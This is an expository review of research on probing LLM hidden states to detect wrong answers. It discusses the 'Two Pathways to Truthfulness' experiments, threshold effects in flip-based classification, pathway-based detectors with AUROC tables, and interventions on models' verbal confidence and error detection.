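Comparing probes at different tokens shows where right and wrong answers are easiest to tell apart, but not how the information got there. To study that, researchers can change part of the model's computation and measure the effect. In the main study of this kind, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, blocking information from the question reversed a probe's prediction for some answers and barely changed it for others. The same split appeared at the token before the answer and at the end of the response, so the split doesn't explain why the answer's last token usually gives the best probe.

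### Four possible reasons for a sharper signal

One possibility is that, when a model samples its response, the hidden states before the answer can't reflect which answer it will draw.

The model may also use attention to check the complete answer against the question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the difference between recall and recognition. People who can't recall a name can often still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

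A different explanation is that the tokens after the answer may lose the signal because their hidden states help predict the words that follow.

Finally, which answer the model gives may predict whether that answer is correct, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, and a probe can identify the answer most easily at the answer tokens.

Sampling can't explain any of the gain in the ten-dataset comparison, because the models there used greedy decoding. A check of the answer could explain why probes work better on the answer's last token than on earlier tokens. It doesn't by itself explain why they also work better there than on later tokens, which can attend to the same question and answer. That requires some information to be lost after the answer, either the check's result or the answer's identity.

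### Blocking the question

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* covers twelve models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including base, instruct and reasoning models. The researchers used 2,000 training and 2,000 test questions from each of PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. GPT-4o marked the exact tokens in the questions and answers.

They began by estimating how much each attention link contributes to the probe's decision. For attention from token i to token j, the saliency is

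S(i,j) = |A(i,j) · ∂L/∂A(i,j)|,

where A is the attention weight and L is the probe's loss. A link has high saliency if it is strong and a small change in it would alter the loss. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, saliency for links from the exact question tokens had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. This suggested that the probe relies on the question for some answers but not for others.

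The researchers then blocked those links. For a probe that reads layer k, they set

A_l(i, E_Q) = 0 for every layer l from 1 to k and every position i after E_Q,

where E_Q stands for the exact question tokens. The model doesn't generate a new response in this test. If it had answered "Columbia" to the question about South Carolina's capital, "Columbia" still enters the model, but its hidden state can no longer draw on "South Carolina" or "capital", either directly or through the tokens in between. The probe, trained on normal hidden states, then scores the altered one.

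The paper calls an answer question-anchored if the probe's prediction flips between "correct" and "wrong", and answer-anchored otherwise. The probe's probability moved substantially for question-anchored answers and stayed nearly constant for answer-anchored ones. The paper plots these shifts by layer but doesn't give an average size. Blocking random question tokens had much less effect, so the shifts weren't caused simply by disturbing the attention.

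### Swapping the subject or removing the question

Another test took questions that had been answered correctly and replaced the subject of each with the subject of a randomly chosen question, but kept the original response. For example, the question might become "What is the capital of Ohio?" while the response still names Columbia. The answer is now almost always wrong, so the probe's prediction should change if it reflects a check of the answer against the question.

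Predictions flipped much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. In both groups, replacing the subject caused more flips than replacing random tokens. So some answer-anchored predictions depend on the question, even though blocking it didn't flip them.

The researchers also ran each response through the model without its question. Predictions shifted substantially for question-anchored answers but stayed stable for answer-anchored ones. They concluded that, in the stable cases, the model gets evidence about truthfulness from the answer itself.

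But a response can restate the question. "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia" is a complete statement, like the ready-made sentences of Marks and Tegmark. Removing the question or swapping its subject leaves that statement intact and true. A stable prediction could therefore come from comparing "Columbia" with "South Carolina" inside the response. The paper doesn't separate responses that restate the question from those that don't.

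### Flips near the threshold

Whether an intervention flips a prediction depends on how far it moves the probe's score and how close that score was to the threshold. Suppose blocking the question lowers the score, w·h + b, by 2 for every answer. All the answers then depend on the question equally. A probability of 0.60 falls to 0.17, so the prediction flips. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 fall to 0.72 and 0.93, so those predictions don't flip. The paper's rule would assign these answers to two different pathways, and the shift in probability would look large in the group that flipped and small in the other.

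The two peaks in saliency have a similar alternative explanation. For a logistic probe, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label. For a correct answer (y = 1), this derivative is −0.01 if the probe gives a probability of 0.99 and −0.4 if it gives 0.60. The saliency of the same link could therefore be 40 times higher at 0.60 than at 0.99, just because the probe is less certain.

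In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) use a detector that combines hidden states with three weaker signals: token probabilities, attention patterns and the contributions of individual layers. Removing one weak signal flipped between 1% and 12% of predictions. In eleven of twelve tests, at least 72% of the flipped predictions had a remaining score within 1 of the threshold, which corresponds to a probability between 0.27 and 0.73. But removing the hidden states flipped predictions at any level of confidence.

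Blocking the question could behave like either kind of removal, and *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* doesn't compare answers with equal starting probabilities. The swap and answer-only tests don't resolve this, because they use the same two groups and any disturbance flips borderline predictions more easily. The experiments show that the exact question tokens affect the probe's prediction, but not whether there are two separate mechanisms or a continuous range of dependence on the question.

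### The link with knowledge

Question-anchored answers were more accurate than answer-anchored ones. For question-anchored answers, the models were also less likely to respond, when asked separately, that they couldn't answer the question. On PopQA, these answers were about better-known people, places and works. The paper interprets this to mean that models rely on information flowing from the question to the answer when they have learned the fact, and on patterns in their own output when they haven't.

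The way the groups are formed could create some of this link. Suppose a probe labels 500 answers correct and 500 wrong, and 80% of each set of labels are right. Blocking the question then flips 300 of the "correct" labels, chosen at random, to "wrong" and changes no others. The 300 answers whose labels flip are the question-anchored ones, and 80% of them are correct. Only 37% of the other 700 are correct, because they include all 500 answers that the probe originally labelled wrong. This gap appears even though, among the answers labelled correct, the flips are unrelated to knowledge. The link with popularity could arise in the same way, since models answer questions about well-known entities more accurately.

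The same example suggests another explanation for what the paper calls self-awareness. A classifier that read the original hidden states predicted which group an answer belonged to, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.93 across three models and four datasets. In the example, repeating the probe's original prediction would give an AUROC of 0.86.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, provide evidence that doesn't depend on a probe's threshold. They blocked attention from the subject of a prompt, such as "Barack Obama" in "Barack Obama studied in the city of", and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer exceeded the average change for correct answers, they classified the error as associated with the subject. One example is "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, which is wrong even though the city is strongly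 linked to him.

With Llama-3-8B, 16% of the errors were of this kind. For the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were other errors. For the least popular, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%. This supports a link between popularity and dependence on the subject, but an answer can depend on the subject and still be wrong.

Associated errors were also much harder to detect. A probe at the last token of the prompt separated correct answers from other errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69. On Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. Because the probe read a token before the answer, these results don't show whether a probe at the answer's last token would detect more of the associated errors.

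### The same split at other tokens

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* repeats the blocking and swapping tests with probes at the token just before the answer and at the last generated token. At each position, the probes read the output of either the attention or the feed-forward block. All six combinations show the same trends.

This makes the split more robust but less useful for choosing a token. At the token before "Columbia", the model hasn't yet processed the answer, so it can't check the answer or use it as evidence. A prediction that stays stable there must rely on something else, such as the unblocked words of the question or the opening words of the response. If similar groups appear before, at and after the answer, they can't explain why the answer's last token works best. Differences in the size of the effect could explain it, but the paper doesn't compare effect sizes across positions.

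A prediction can also depend on the question without any check of the answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* notes that a probe can learn to predict correct answers to yes-or-no questions and more errors on history questions. Blocking "South Carolina" and "capital" removes both clues to the question's difficulty and the information needed to check "Columbia". The swap test has a similar problem because the new subject may be more obscure than the old one.

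### Two detectors that use the split

The researchers built two detectors on these findings. Mixture-of-Probes trains one probe on question-anchored answers and another on answer-anchored ones. The classifier that predicts the group supplies a weight π, and the final probability is

p = π·p_Q + (1 − π)·p_A.

The other detector, Pathway Reweighting, changes how strongly the answer attends to the question. In each layer, it multiplies the attention from exact answer tokens to exact question tokens by

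1 + π·α_Q − (1 − π)·α_A,

where α_Q and α_A are positive numbers learned together with the probe. This strengthens the link for answers that look question-anchored and weakens it for the others. The changes apply only during detection and not when the model generates its response.

The table gives the average AUROC over the four datasets, calculated from the paper's individual results. The single probe reads the last exact answer token. The column for two ordinary probes is a control in which neither probe specialises in one group.

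| Model | Single probe | Two ordinary probes | Mixture-of-Probes | Pathway Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.872 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.833 | 0.860 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.815 | 0.819 | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.845 | 0.864 |

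Mixture-of-Probes raises AUROC by 0.027 on average and Pathway Reweighting by 0.052. The paper reports gains of up to 10%, although the largest, from 0.748 to 0.865 on Natural Questions with the 1B model, is slightly higher. Using two ordinary probes adds only 0.004 on average, so specialisation helps. Choosing between the specialised probes at random lowers AUROC by 0.09 compared with a single probe.

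These gains make the split useful for detection, but they aren't strong evidence for two mechanisms. Two linear probes with a learned weight can represent patterns that one linear probe can't, even if the groups mostly reflect the original predictions. Pathway Reweighting also trains extra parameters directly on the correctness labels. The paper doesn't test the same rescaling without the group classifier, a comparison that would show how much the two pathways contribute.

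Pathway Reweighting also takes more work than a normal probe. It requires finding the exact tokens in both the question and the answer. It also requires a second pass through the model, because π depends on hidden states from an unmodified pass.

### Interventions on the model's own judgement

The experiments in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* show what influences the probe, but not what made the model choose its answer or whether the model ever uses the information that the probe reads. Two studies led by Google DeepMind researchers address the second question by intervening on the model's assessment of its answers, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA.

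In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), the model received a question and its own short answer, followed by a line break and a request to state its confidence. The researchers shifted one hidden state at a time along a direction that separates high from low confidence. Shifting the hidden state at the answer's last token or at the line break changed the stated confidence, but shifting it at the token before the answer, the answer's first token or the token after the line break had no effect.

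When they blocked the line break's attention to the answer's last token, the first token of the stated confidence changed in about 20% of trials, compared with about 10% when they blocked a control link. The effect was largest in layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the line break had a similar effect in layers 30 to 36. The information therefore seems to move from the answer to the line break, and then to the point where the model states its confidence.

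The line break stores information about confidence as well as the answer's words. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced its hidden state with one from a low-confidence trial, the model's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between trials with similar confidence had much less effect.

In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma whether its own answers were correct. It labelled 98% of its correct answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. They used d′ to measure how well these judgements separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning no separation. Replacing the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09.

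The researchers then restored one original hidden state at a time. Restoring the answer's last token at layer 15 brought d′ back to 1.23, and restoring the line break at layer 30 brought it to 0.89. The first result is hard to interpret because restoring that state also gives the model back the answer. The second is better evidence that the model has evaluated the answer by the line break, before it processes the request to verify the answer.

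Removing the information from the line break alone had no effect. At layer 27, removing it from the answer's last token reduced d′ to 0.82, and removing it from both reduced d′ to 0.31. The two tokens therefore carry overlapping information. This fits the ten-dataset comparison, where the token just after the answer worked almost as well as the answer's last token.

These experiments are the best evidence that models check a completed answer, but they concern the model's opinion, which is often wrong. In the tests by Lu, correctness probes often followed that opinion when it conflicted with the truth. This pattern developed across the middle and later layers and remained after controls for the response's length and probability. A probe at the answer may therefore partly read the result of a check that misses many errors.

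The same experiments provide little evidence about whether later tokens lose the signal because they help predict other text. Probes 6 to 18 tokens after the line break predicted the model's judgement about as well as probes at the line break. Restoring the hidden state one or nine tokens after the line break had no effect on that judgement. Restoring the prompt's last token at layer 35 brought d′ fully back, but the model gives its verdict directly from that token. A few extra tokens therefore don't necessarily erase the signal. But these tokens belonged to instructions about verifying the answer, whereas in a free response the model moves on to other content, and no intervention here tests whether that change causes the loss.

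### Before the answer

Part of the signal exists before the model generates anything. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on hidden states taken after the model had read the question, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from three families. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right, including on new sets of factual questions, and did better than the models' stated confidence.

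Liu and colleagues measured how much the answer adds by removing all the features from either the question or the answer and retraining their detector. The model answered from memory with greedy decoding. On a test set of questions that require several facts, the AUROC was 0.839 with all features, 0.837 without the question's features and 0.831 without the answer's. On TriviaQA, which was not used to train the detector, the corresponding scores were 0.874, 0.882 and 0.842. The answer's features matter most, but the detector can recover much of the same information from the question.

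Sampled responses show the limits of the earlier state more clearly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used a probe to predict which multiple-choice option the model was about to give. On 155 wrong responses, the probe predicted the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option the model actually gave only 17.4% of the time. About 88% of the model's readable answers were correct, so the probe seems to predict the model's usual answer and miss the cases where it gives another. This supports the sampling explanation, although the evidence comes from a probe and not an intervention.

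### The answer's identity

The swap test in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* gives some evidence that probes don't only read the answer's identity. The test swaps the subject but keeps the response the same, so a probe that relied only on the response's words would never change its prediction. Predictions do flip among question-anchored answers, so something else must cause those flips.

In answer-anchored cases, however, a probe that only recognized which answer was given would produce the same results, because its prediction would not change when the researchers blocked or removed the question. In trivia, for example, a probe could learn that famous names are correct more often than obscure ones. The "self-contained evidence" that the paper describes may therefore be little more than a statistical link between certain answers and correctness.

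Liu and colleagues also tested classifiers that use only the text of the question and answer. On the type of questions used in training, a fine-tuned text model scored 0.831, compared with the detector's 0.839. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.765, compared with 0.874. The wording can account for most of the performance on questions like those used in training, but the internal signals transfer better to new ones. Because these classifiers use whole texts, they don't show how much of the answer token's advantage over the last generated token comes from the answer's identity.
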